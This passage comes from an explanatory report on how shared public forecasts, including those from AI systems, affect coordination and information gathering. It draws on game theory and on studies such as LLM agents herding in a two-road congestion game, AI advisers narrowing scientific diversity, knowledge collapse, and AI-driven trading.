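In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a little private uncertainty about the facts can leave only one outcome. Economists call games of this kind global games. Here, governments are unsure what share the scheme needs, and each has its own evidence about it. They also think it possible that the scheme would work with almost no members or fail even if everyone joined. The argument then goes as follows:

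1. A government joins if its evidence suggests that the scheme needs few enough members, so there is some cut-off between joining and staying out.
2. A government exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether its evidence is more or less optimistic than the others'. It therefore regards every possible turnout, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely.
3. Let s* be the highest required share at which the scheme still works. From the borderline government's point of view, the chance that turnout reaches s* is 1 − s*.
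4. That government is indifferent between joining and staying out, so this chance must equal the cost of joining, 0.4. The scheme therefore works only if it needs less than 60% of governments.

If the scheme actually needs 70% of governments to join, it fails, even though every government would gain if they all joined. When private evidence is typically off by 20 percentage points, about 40% of governments join anyway, and each loses 0.4.

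A public forecast of the required share changes the second step. The borderline government can now compare its evidence with a number that everyone else has also seen, so it no longer regards every turnout as equally likely. If the forecast is precise enough, there can again be more than one outcome. There is only one outcome for every possible forecast if

α / √β ≤ √(2π), or about 2.5

where we measure the required share from 0 to 1. When private evidence typically misses by 20 points, a forecast that misses by less than about 28 points breaks this condition. If the forecast typically misses by 10 points, as in the running example, the ratio is 20. What happens then depends on the number in the forecast:

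| Forecast of the share needed | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 15% | Practically everyone joins |
| About 15% to 91% | Either practically everyone joins or practically nobody does |
| Above about 91% | Practically nobody joins |

The forecast may therefore lead governments to the bad outcome. Suppose it puts the required share at 95% when the true share is 50%. With only their own evidence, about 77% of governments would join and the scheme would work, but with the forecast almost none do. Even a government whose own evidence is encouraging stays out, because it expects the others to be discouraged.

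Underestimating how many people a scheme needs can help it succeed. If the shared forecast is that 10% must join, but the scheme really needs 70%, everyone joins and it works. It would have failed if people had relied on private evidence alone. The most accurate forecast therefore doesn't always produce the best result.

In the wide middle range, the forecast makes full participation possible but doesn't ensure it. If governments expect their neighbours to stay out, they will stay out too, even if the forecast is exactly right. They need some further reason to expect the others to join.

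### Recommendations that carry no facts

A public recommendation can provide that reason, even if it contains no information about the facts. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. For example, two governments might each have to choose a format for reporting AI incidents. They benefit only if they choose the same one, but they have different favourites. In each cell, the first number is the first government's payoff and the second is the other's.

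| | Second government chooses A | Second government chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First government chooses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First government chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

With nothing to guide them, each might choose at random. In the equilibrium where both do this, each picks its own favourite two thirds of the time, so they match in only 4 cases out of 9. Each gets an average payoff of 2/3.

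Suppose instead that both governments watch a coin toss, with heads meaning A and tails meaning B. A government that expects the other to follow the coin gets 1 or 2 by following it too, and nothing by choosing the other format. If both follow it, they always match and each gets 1.5 on average, even though the coin contains no information about which format is better. A recommendation from an AI system could serve the same purpose, as long as each government knows that the other has seen it and expects it to comply.

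In a correlated equilibrium, everyone wants to follow their recommendation if the others follow theirs. The simplest case is a public recommendation, but recommendations can also be private and differ from person to person. The recommendation doesn't have to be good. If both governments got 2 when both used format A and 1 when both used format B, they would still follow a public recommendation of B, because neither would want to switch alone.

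*The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017) tested whether people follow "sunspots", the economists' term for signals that carry no facts. Students played 80 rounds in pairs, with partners changing within groups of six. Each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer the two numbers were. Before choosing, some saw a signal of 0 or 100, which had no effect on their payoffs.

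Without a signal, all six groups settled on 50. With a public signal, all six learned to choose whatever number it showed, without training or advice. But groups with the signal didn't earn more. They averaged 195.4 points per round out of a possible 200, compared with 199.2 for groups without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment shows that a public signal can change what people choose, but because 50 was already an obvious choice, it doesn't measure how much a signal helps when there isn't one.

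There is also some evidence that people will follow a signal to a worse outcome. Fehr and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna in which such signals kept participants at an equilibrium that paid less than another. But in an experiment by Beugnot and co-authors, people didn't follow the signal when one option was both safer and better paid. A bad recommendation may therefore be most dangerous when the better option is risky to try alone, as it is with joining the inspection scheme.

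### Which gains require common knowledge?

How much of the coordination gain survives when the forecast is only a common signal depends on the kind of action.

For choices like levels of preparation, much of it can survive. One example is the five governments in Woodford's version, with r = 3/4 and the same forecast and private evidence as before.

| What the governments receive | Each government's typical miss | Typical distance between two governments |
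|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 20 points | 28.3 points |
| Common signal | 8.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Public signal | 9.5 points | 1.7 points |

A common signal brings the governments much closer together, even though they don't intend it, because they all give it four fifths of the weight. This provides about 97% of the welfare gain that the public forecast would. Narrowing the gap further, from 5.7 points to 1.7, requires common knowledge, because governments make this additional move only when they expect the others to move towards the forecast too.

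That last step matters more when the forecast is poor. If the forecast is as precise as each government's own evidence, a common signal provides 82% of the gain. If the forecast is only an eighth as precise, a common signal provides 46%. Governments then have little reason to follow the forecast as evidence, and most of its value comes from their all knowing that they share it.

The inspection scheme loses more. Suppose that it needs 70% of governments to join, and each privately receives a correct forecast of this threshold but assumes that the others have only their own independent evidence. The 60% limit from the global game still applies, so the scheme fails, with about 3% of governments joining. The forecast saves most of the others from paying for a scheme that was going to fail. If the same forecast were public, all the governments could join and the scheme would succeed.

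In theory, a private recommendation that contains no facts gives governments no reason to follow it. If a chatbot privately tells two governments to choose format A, neither has any reason to think the other received the same advice. They might still choose the same format if both follow the chatbot out of habit, but reasoning about each other wouldn't lead them to do so.

Even a small doubt about whether others received the signal can undo coordination. In another version of the experiment by Fehr and colleagues, each student had a 90% chance of seeing the signal. If it shows 100, and your partner will choose 100 after seeing it and 50 otherwise, your best choice is 95. A partner who works this out should choose 90.5 after seeing the signal. You should then choose about 86, and the reasoning continues down to 50. Four of the six groups did settle on 50. The other two followed the signal,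 which theory rules out. When nearly everyone sees the signal, stopping the reasoning early lowers your payoff only slightly, which may be why some people did.

Competing signals also weakened coordination. When students received a private signal as well as a public one, only 5 of 12 groups learned to follow the public signal. Pairs matched 55% of the time, compared with 83% when they had only the public signal. In theory, the students should have ignored the private signals. Governments that receive a published forecast and also consult their own AI systems could have the same difficulty, even if they would all prefer to follow the published number.

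## What happens when people do better by choosing differently?

A shared forecast is hardest to use well when people gain by choosing differently, because it gives everyone the same reason to make the same choice.

In theory, governments can allow for this. Suppose the five governments lend one another their emergency response teams, so each wants to make up for any shortfall it expects from the rest. If a government thinks the right level is 44 and expects the others to average 41.3, it aims for 46.7. These numbers come from the earlier formula for the equilibrium action with r set to −1, which replaces the wish to match others with an equally strong wish to offset them. Each government then gives the forecast two thirds of the weight, less than the four fifths that the forecast's precision justifies.

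The adjustment works because each government can change its level by a few points and has its own evidence. But many decisions are all-or-nothing, and people often know little beyond what everyone else has seen.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In the two-road game from the first section, a trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers choose the same road. If p is the share of drivers on one road, the average trip takes

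60 + 160 × (p − 1/2)² minutes

An even split is therefore best for the group. If the number of drivers is even, it is also the only stable outcome, because under any other split a driver on the busier road could save time by switching.

Suppose a navigation app announces that only 30% of drivers will take Road A. Drivers switch to it because they expect it to be quiet, and 70% end up there. The forecast is self-defeating, meaning that it turns out wrong because people believed it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make reliable economic forecasting impossible.

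Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction. The forecaster would work out what drivers would do in response to each forecast the app could publish. If a small change in the forecast always causes only a small change in the outcome, at least one forecast must come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain this by drawing a square with the forecast on the horizontal side and the outcome on the vertical side. The line showing the outcome of each forecast runs unbroken from the left edge to the right, so it must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. For example, if a forecast of 30% leads to 70%, a forecast of 40% leads to 60%, and the pattern continues, a forecast of 50% comes true.

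Simon was interested in elections, where a predicted landslide may persuade the favourite's supporters to stay at home. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula for cases where a more extreme forecast moves the true chance closer to 50%. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing 90% lowers the chance to about 64%. Publishing 78% lowers it to 78%, so 78% is the correct forecast to publish.

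The argument can fail in the road example. If every driver takes whichever road the app says will be quieter, a forecast that 49% will take Road A sends everyone there, and a forecast of 51% sends nobody. The forecaster also needs to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) considers this a very demanding requirement. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

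*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a more encouraging answer. A forecaster can learn from how people responded to earlier forecasts, and this is often no harder than ordinary prediction, even when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in behavior. The method allows some randomness in what the forecaster publishes. But Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass demanding tests of accuracy while explaining none of the variation in what happens. For example, the app could forecast that 49% of drivers will take Road A on half of all days and 51% on the rest, in random order. The forecasts would average 50%, and so would the actual share of drivers on Road A, but every day all the drivers would be stuck on the same road.

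When people want to match each other, forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling instead. Depositors who expect a run on their bank withdraw their money and cause one. Palacio-Vera shows that in such cases a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even when no correct private prediction was possible. In the inspection scheme from the last section, a forecast that nobody will join comes true if people believe it, and so does a forecast that everybody will. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer forecasting that everybody will join.

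Errors in a self-fulfilling forecast are also harder to detect. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening and the published forecast is 80%, an error of 40 percentage points. If the forecast then raises the true chance to 60%, anyone who checks it afterwards will find an error of only 20 points.

### Does traffic information reduce traffic?

De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) questioned the assumption that giving drivers information reduces congestion. In their model of a morning rush hour, commuters choose when to leave and which of two routes to take, and the capacity of each route varies unpredictably. Telling all drivers the exact capacities lowers the expected cost of travel. Imperfect information may not lower it, because drivers can change their departure times in ways that make congestion worse.

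People may need time to adjust. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, a laboratory experiment, informing everyone was counterproductive in the short run, but in the long run informing some or all participants gave better results than informing nobody. *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information* reports two laboratory studies in which people chose departure times with varying amounts of public information about past departures. Congestion occurred in every version of the first study, at about the cost that theory predicted.

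### Fifty agents and one warning

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether AI agents would adjust too. They had 50 agents play the two-road game for 60 rounds, using the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, for every agent. Before choosing, each agent saw its own roads and travel times from the last five days, along with that day's broadcast, if there was one. The instructions also asked it to consider how other drivers might react. The researchers compared four conditions, with ten runs of each:

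| Broadcast | Mean travel time | Average share on the busier road | Share choosing the previous day's quieter road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 98% | 96% |
| The previous day's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | 73% | 69% |
| A tip naming the previous day's quieter road | 64 minutes | 63% | 54% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers were expected to follow it | 95 minutes | 96% | 4% |

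Without a broadcast, the crowd moved back and forth between the roads. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other. All 29 on the slower road then switched, but 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. From then on, nearly everyone switched every morning. The agents moved together without a shared message because they reacted in the same way to similar experiences.

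With the warning, agents stayed on the crowded road because they expected others to move to the quieter one. That left the quieter road almost empty, and the next day's broadcast recommended it again with the same warning. Ezaki and colleagues continued these ten runs to round 100, and none of the groups escaped this pattern. They analysed the agents' stated reasons in one run, and 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although such explanations don't necessarily show how a model reached its choice.

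When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the busy road took 95.2 minutes. Any one of the 47 would have needed only 26.4 minutes if it had switched while the others stayed. This failure differs from that of the inspection scheme, where no government could gain by joining alone. If the agents had ignored every message and tossed a coin, their trips would have averaged 60.8 minutes, less than with any of the four broadcasts.

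More information didn't always help. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the tip alone increased it from 64 to 80 because too many agents then followed the tip.

In groups of 20, the warning shortened the average trip when 5 or 10 agents received it and the rest saw the travel times. The average was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with 5 agents warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. About 70% of agents chose the quieter road when they saw travel times, and about 4% did when they saw the warning, so their opposite mistakes partly cancelled out in mixed groups. Warning about 30% of agents should therefore produce an even split on average, but the best results came at slightly lower shares, with 5 of 20 or 12 of 50 agents warned.

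### People on the same roads

People did much better with the same messages. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people to play 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Trips averaged 62.0 minutes in the groups that saw travel times and 61.8 in those that saw the tip and warning, about the same as the 62 minutes that coin tosses would have given.

About four in five participants said the broadcasts had influenced them moderately or strongly. Some usually took the recommended road, others usually avoided it, and overall participants took it 51% of the time. With the warning, only 11 of 120 people took the recommended road in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, compared with 98 of 100 agents in runs of the same size. These differences between people probably helped keep the roads balanced, although the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

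Another 240 people then shared the roads with AI agents, in 24 groups of 20. Everyone saw the tip and warning.

| AI agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents in the group, people took it 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. They seem to have learned this from their travel times, because they had little idea how many agents they were playing with. On average, they guessed that agents made up between 63% and 69% of the group, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

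People can only compensate up to a point when agents crowd onto one road. If ten agents do so, ten people can balance them by taking the other road. If 15 agents do so, five people can at best achieve a split of 15 to 5, with trips of 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for themselves. The actual results came close to this, with a group average of 71 minutes. That is far better than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but the average doesn't show how unequal the trips were. If people had to make the trips their agents chose, those who delegated would be much worse off than those who chose for themselves.

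### What comes from the game and what comes from the model

Some of these results are simple arithmetic and would hold for any group playing this game. Leaving out days that follow an exactly even split, the average time lost, compared with an even split every day, is

160 × [(average share choosing the quieter road − 1/2)² + variance of that share]

where the quieter road is the one that had fewer drivers the day before. A group loses time if it consistently leans one way, and also if its response varies a lot from day to day. This applies equally to people and to AI agents. The formula doesn't predict how a particular group will respond to a message, which is where the choice of model matters.

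The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents less likely to take the recommended road. The rate fell from 26% to 13% for Claude and from 24% to 13% for Gemini. But average trips became only about 3 minutes longer for Claude and 5 minutes longer for Gemini, and neither model met the researchers' definition of being locked onto one road. Both chose the busy road more often, but their choices also varied less from day to day, which offset much of the added travel time.

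Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered shortened the average trip under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Their trips averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone, and adding the warning made no consistent difference. So a newer model that reasons by default can do worse than an older one. An agent can reasonably avoid a recommended road if it expects others to follow the tip, unless they all reason the same way.

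Ezaki and colleagues didn't test groups that mixed different models, which might have spread out more. Telling the agents to consider other drivers may also have encouraged them not to follow the tip. And since the two roads were identical, drivers had nothing to learn except what the others would do. A forecast of the danger from AI incidents also gives governments information about the danger itself, so it could be worth having even if it made them act too much alike.

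### When a group is searching for something new

Variety helps a group of researchers for a different reason. A scientist who tries an unusual method may gain nothing, but if it works, others can copy it. Drivers who avoid a crowded road save time the same day, so they have an immediate reason to spread out. Scientists have less reason to try different methods, because much of the benefit goes to others.

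*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates communities of 100 scientists, some with access to an AI adviser and some without. A scientist's method consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each depends on several of the others, so a change that improves one method may make another worse. Scientists can also get stuck with a method that no single change would improve, even though much better ones exist. On their own, they can explore only the decisions in their speciality, which covers 5, 10 or 15 of the 20.

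In each round, a scientist does one of three things:

- With a probability of 10% or 20%, it looks at the methods of the scientists it is connected to and copies the best one.
- Otherwise, it may ask the AI, which covers 10 of the 20 decisions. The AI recommends the settings used by whichever scientist in the community is currently the most successful, and takes no account of the rest of the asker's method.
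- If it doesn't ask the AI, it tries changing one decision within its speciality.

Each simulated scientist adopts a new method only if it is better than the scientist's current one. Fazelpour and colleagues measured success by the average quality of the scientists' methods. To measure diversity, they counted how many decisions two scientists differed on, averaged that count over all pairs, and added up the averages over time. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

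The AI reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average. Whether this was harmful depended mostly on how separable the AI's half of the problem was from the other half. When at least 80% of the dependencies stayed within each half, low or moderate use of the AI led to better methods. When 70% or fewer did, the AI brought little benefit at best, and heavy use made the final methods worse.

The harm had two causes. Sometimes everyone adopted a good method early and stopped looking before anyone had found a better one. And when the two halves were closely linked, the AI's suggestions often didn't suit the rest of a scientist's method, so the scientist rejected them and lost a round that could have been used to explore.

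The AI produced substantial gains in the first tenth of the rounds for scientists with either narrow or broad specialities. Scientists who could explore only 5 decisions kept a small part of this gain, but those who could explore 15 often ended up with worse methods than they would have found without the AI. A short trial would therefore have made the AI look useful even in communities that it later harmed.

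Copying a random scientist from the top tenth, instead of always copying the best one, helped only when the two halves were largely separate. A personalised AI, which identified the single change that would most improve each user's method, helped across a wider range of problems. At low rates of use, it preserved diversity or slightly increased it. The gains were larger when scientists focused their own exploration on decisions the AI didn't cover.

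These results follow entirely from the rules of the simulation, which included no real AI model. The uniform adviser only passes on settings that somebody already uses, and a journal that sent everyone the current best method would have the same effect. The personalised adviser can suggest something new, but in the main simulations it has exact information about how much each change would help, which no real system has. The simulated scientists also recognise bad advice immediately, so they lose only one round to it. Real researchers may not discover for years that a recommended method was wrong, so uniform advice could do more damage in practice than in the simulation.

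## Does a shared forecast stop people gathering or revealing what they know?

A free forecast usually leads people to gather less information themselves. This can be harmless, since information costs money and the forecast may replace it, but it is harmful when the missing information would have helped others. A forecast can also stop people from revealing information they still have, because their choices no longer depend on it.

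### Why people gather less

This report has so far assumed that each government has its own evidence, whatever the forecaster does. In practice, a ministry has to pay for testing teams and intelligence, and it can decide how much to buy.

Suppose a government cares only about the facts. With a forecast of precision α and evidence of precision β, its average squared miss is 1/(α + β). If each unit of precision costs c, the government keeps buying evidence until another unit would cost more than it is worth. That happens when

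α + β = 1/√c

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the forecast, so each unit of precision the forecaster provides replaces one unit that the government would have bought. The government ends up knowing no more than before, but it saves money. Once the forecast alone is precise enough, the government buys nothing.

In the running example, we can count the precision of each government's own evidence as 1 and set the cost of evidence so that a government without a forecast buys that much. On that scale, the forecast has a precision of 4, so all five governments would close their testing teams. They would typically miss by 10 points, which is better than the 20 with their own evidence alone but worse than the 8.9 they could achieve with both sources.

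Governments that want to match each other cut back faster. In Morris and Shin's contest from the second section, they buy

β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

so at r = 3/4 each unit of precision in the forecast replaces four units of their own. The table shows what this does to welfare, which now includes the cost of evidence. Because r is 3/4, misses count for a quarter of their size.

| Forecast's precision (α) | Evidence each government buys (β) | Mean squared miss | Cost of evidence | Welfare |
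|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no forecast) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.25 |
| 1/8 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.125 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.06 |

In the third row, the forecast is poor, typically missing by 40 points. Governments rely on it completely and miss by twice as much as they did without it, yet welfare rises because they stop buying evidence to outdo each other. Without a forecast, the last unit of evidence costs each government 1 but improves the group's accuracy by only 1/4. The rest of its value to the buyer is an advantage over the others in the matching contest, which cancels out across the group.

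This measure of welfare includes only what governments gain and spend. If citizens suffer when their government prepares badly, the harm from a fourfold rise in the mean squared miss could easily outweigh the savings.

Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, studied crowding out in a much wider range of settings. They found that people may gather the wrong amount of information even when they use it in the way that is best for the group. Compared with a case where private evidence is fixed, crowding out makes a public forecast less valuable if people were gathering too little to begin with, and more valuable if they were gathering too much, as in the table. Szkup (2012), in slides also titled *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, describes a case where a wider spread of choices harms everyone. Each government gathers too little because it ignores the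 benefit to others of making its own choices less erratic.

### Does the cost of evidence matter?

In the table, every unit of precision costs the same. Ui (2014) proved in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition* that this is the only case in which a better forecast can never lower welfare in the contest. If each extra unit costs more than the last, a better forecast can lower welfare.

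It seems more realistic to assume that new information costs more as a ministry gathers more of it. Reading its companies' incident reports is cheap, but a tenth specialist may add little that the first nine missed. When a forecast arrives, the ministry keeps its cheapest evidence, so it cuts back less and saves less. The smaller savings may no longer make up for the harm from overweighting the forecast.

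Ui showed that if the cost of evidence is proportional to β raised to the power ρ (rho), a better forecast can do harm only if r is above (ρ + 1)/(2ρ). This limit is 3/4 if ρ is 2 and 2/3 if ρ is 3. As ρ grows and costs rise more steeply, it approaches 1/2, the limit in the original model.

The range of harmful forecasts is also small. With ρ = 3 and r = 3/4, and governments again starting with a precision of 1, improving the forecast lowers welfare only while its precision is below about 0.056, compared with 1/8 when evidence was fixed. In the running example, a forecast that poor would typically miss by about 85 points, far more than if it answered 50 every time. A forecaster may not know what evidence costs its users, but Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, found that a more precise forecast always improves the worst case in this contest.

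*Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) assumes that people can choose exactly what to learn, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty they remove. Under that assumption, a better forecast leaves people who want to match each other with less information in total. It can also do harm when people care less about matching each other than the original model requires. Whether crowding out makes a public forecast safer or riskier therefore depends on how people learn.

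### Forecasts that encourage people to gather more

Free information can lead people to gather more of their own. Suppose a government will raise its alert level only if an attack is more likely than not, and it currently puts the chance at 25%. A test that is right two times in three could raise that to 40% at most, which wouldn't change the decision, so the test isn't worth buying. But if the government will also get a free forecast of the same quality, warnings from both would raise the chance to 57%, so the test may be worth buying.

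*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) predicts this effect when people initially lean towards one answer, and its laboratory results broadly match the prediction. *The Crowding-In Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* (Aoyagi, 2025) finds that financial traders' demand for private information first rises and then falls as public information improves.

There is also evidence of crowding out from laboratory markets (Ruiz-Buforna, Alfarano and colleagues, 2018, *Crowding out effect and traders’ overreliance on public information in financial markets*) and from real ones. *More is Less* examines a policy that made companies' internal information easier for outside investors to obtain. It concludes that such policies may make markets more efficient but also discourage outsiders from gathering information, which can lead companies to make worse decisions. Managers already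 know what is in their own company's reports, so they learn from its share price only if investors have found out something else.

### When one person's work also teaches others

In the models above, nobody else learns from a government's evidence, but investigations often produce knowledge that others can use. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix one system, but publicly explaining the fix could help thousands of others.

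Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a model around this by-product. To do a task well, people need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as a patient's symptoms. Over many generations, the following happens:

1. Each person decides how much effort to put into learning. Effort improves their knowledge of their own case and also adds a little to general knowledge.
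2. The community pools these small contributions and passes them on. The world keeps changing, so old knowledge gradually loses its value.
3. AI gives each person advice about their own case. Effort becomes less worthwhile, and people make less of it.
4. The next generation inherits less general knowledge. Knowing the details of a case is useless without it, so effort becomes less worthwhile still.

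If X is the precision of general knowledge, e is each person's effort and N is the size of the community, the next generation inherits a precision of

1 / [1/(X + Ne) + variance of the changes in the world]

with units chosen so that one unit of effort adds one unit of precision. The next table works out where this process settles in an invented case. N is 10, the variance is 1/4 and effort costs e²/2. Without effort or AI, people know their own case with a precision of 1. A task succeeds if both estimates are within 1 of the truth.

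| Precision of the AI's advice | Effort compared with no AI | Right about the general question | Right about their own case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| 1 | 44% | 76% | 85% | 65% |
| 2 | 20% | 69% | 92% | 63% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 53% | 97% | 51% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 28% | 99.7% | 28% |

In this table, people in every generation are better off with the AI's advice than without it, given what they inherit. But by using it, they leave less to later generations.

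Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as the AI's advice becomes more accurate, long-run welfare rises up to some level of accuracy (which may be zero) and then falls. The proof assumes a mild condition on what people initially know about their own case.

A complete, self-reinforcing collapse of general knowledge requires effort to be very sensitive to its reward. If a 1% drop in the reward reduces effort by more than 4%, a community that starts with little general knowledge loses all of it, and once the AI's accuracy passes a critical level, every community does. In the table, a 1% drop in the reward reduces effort by only 1%, so most general knowledge is lost but some always remains.

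Pooling people's contributions more effectively always raises welfare in the model and makes collapse less likely, but the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the community's size. The results also imply that, in a very large community at risk of collapse, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the critical accuracy, so a regulator aiming for the best outcome would have little room for error.

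### How convincing is the collapse?

The result depends on the strong assumptions that knowledge of a particular case has no value without general knowledge, that nobody earns anything by adding to general knowledge, and that AI doesn't add to it.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the last of these the weakest. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has already given biologists a large body of new general knowledge. AI can also make it easier to turn a private solution into a public explanation, so less effort produces more shared knowledge.

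Acemoglu and colleagues tried two versions of the model in which AI contributes to general knowledge. In the first, it adds a fixed amount in each generation, so the stock never reaches zero, but it still shrinks as personal advice improves. In the second, AI gets better at pooling what people learn as its advice improves, but general knowledge still vanishes in the long run unless the pooling improves very quickly. Neither version covers an AI that makes more discoveries of its own as it becomes more capable, which could reverse the result.

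Kallel and El Louadi also point out that the collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when AI helps them, which nobody has measured. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties that may keep them learning. People have also predicted mental decline from new technologies since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory. Kallel and El Louadi don't treat this history as proof that today's warnings are wrong, because AI can replace reasoning, while writing replaced only the storage of its results.

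Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes people learn only for their own immediate benefit. Real communities include older experts who teach and check others' work, and AI advice doesn't remove their reasons for doing so. Robbins is right that even a few such people would keep general knowledge above zero. But in the model they would have the same effect as an AI that adds a fixed amount of knowledge, so general knowledge could still fall a long way before reaching the minimum they maintain.

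In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that the model understates the danger, because markets pay well for personal predictions and poorly for checking and sharing knowledge.

The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and co-authors found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model's first steps, but Kallel and El Louadi note that the same discussions may have moved to private chats or company websites. No one has yet documented the later steps, in which general knowledge shrinks and AI advice gets worse as a result.

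The model's implications for shared forecasts are less discouraging than its title suggests. In the model, personal advice displaces effort, while general knowledge that everyone shares makes effort more worthwhile. A public forecast of the overall danger from AI incidents might therefore encourage a ministry to find out how exposed its own hospitals are. But it would also give the ministry less reason to make its own estimate of the overall danger, as in the earlier models. The effect on information gathering depends on whether the forecast answers the question people would otherwise investigate or makes a different question more useful to ask.

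### Information that people have but stop using

Even if people keep all their private evidence, a better forecast can stop others from learning about it. Financial markets illustrate this because share prices normally spread private information. An investor who learns that a company's orders are unexpectedly strong buys its shares, and the price rises.

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, asks what happens when investors get better AI for analysing public records. An investor's response to a private clue is

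(how much the clue changes the forecast) / (caution × remaining uncertainty)

If the AI has already inferred strong sales from published reports, the clue changes the forecast less, so the investor trades on it less. But the investor is also less uncertain, which encourages larger trades. The two effects can cancel exactly if the clue is about the payoff itself, but not if it is about the company's underlying condition and the payoff also depends on luck.

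Shimao's theorem shows that, under certain assumptions about how investors forecast, a better analysis of public data weakens their overall response to clues about underlying conditions when they first start using the analysis.

In one simulated market, the precision of new private information in prices falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrives. After investors retrain their systems on the new prices, it falls to 2.07, about 16% below where it started. In one example, much of the additional loss comes from investors who haven't bought the better AI but have retrained their old systems on prices that other investors' AI has changed.

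The same prices become more useful to people who can't analyse the public record well. As advanced AI spreads through a simulated market, the information in prices beyond the best public analysis falls by about 13%, but the information a less capable observer can learn from them rises by about 36%. Prices come to reflect more of what powerful computers have worked out from public documents and less of what investors have discovered for themselves.

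Shimao also trained neural networks to trade with each other. As advanced AI spread, seeing the price became 12.4% more useful to a limited forecaster and 6.8% less useful to an advanced one. The benefit of upgrading to the advanced system fell by 44%. These figures are averages over three training runs in artificial markets.

Two further tests used real data but didn't observe AI trading. In the first, models predicted 58,807 quarterly company earnings figures. Adding current market information reduced the squared error of a simple model by 0.60%, but that of a better, richer model by only 0.14%.

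The other test gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial data on 50 cases, along with an invented private estimate of the company's next earnings. When the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less in response to the private estimate. This result fits the theory, but the test compared only two models, which differ in many ways.

A government might respond to a better forecast in the same way. It could keep its intelligence service but adjust its preparations less when the service reports something new. Its neighbours, who see only the preparations, would then learn less from them.

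### How a group can settle on the wrong answer

The problem is worse when people make all-or-nothing decisions one after another, as in the 1992 herding models from the first section. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called the result an informational cascade.

Suppose many governments must decide in turn whether to raise their alert level. At the start, either choice is equally likely to be right. Each government has private evidence that points to the right choice two times in three, and it can see what earlier governments decided but not why.

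The first government follows its own evidence. If the second government's evidence agrees with that decision, it does the same. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose both raise their alert levels, but the third government's evidence points against doing so. The first two decisions favour a higher alert by odds of 5 to 2, and the third government's evidence counts against it by only 2 to 1, so the third government raises its alert level too. It would have done so whatever its evidence, so its decision reveals nothing about that evidence, and every later government faces the same odds.

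After two decisions, there are three possibilities:

- Both governments are right (probability 5/9), and everyone follows them.
- Both are wrong (2/9), and everyone follows them.
- They disagree (2/9). Their decisions cancel out, and the third government is in the same position as the first.

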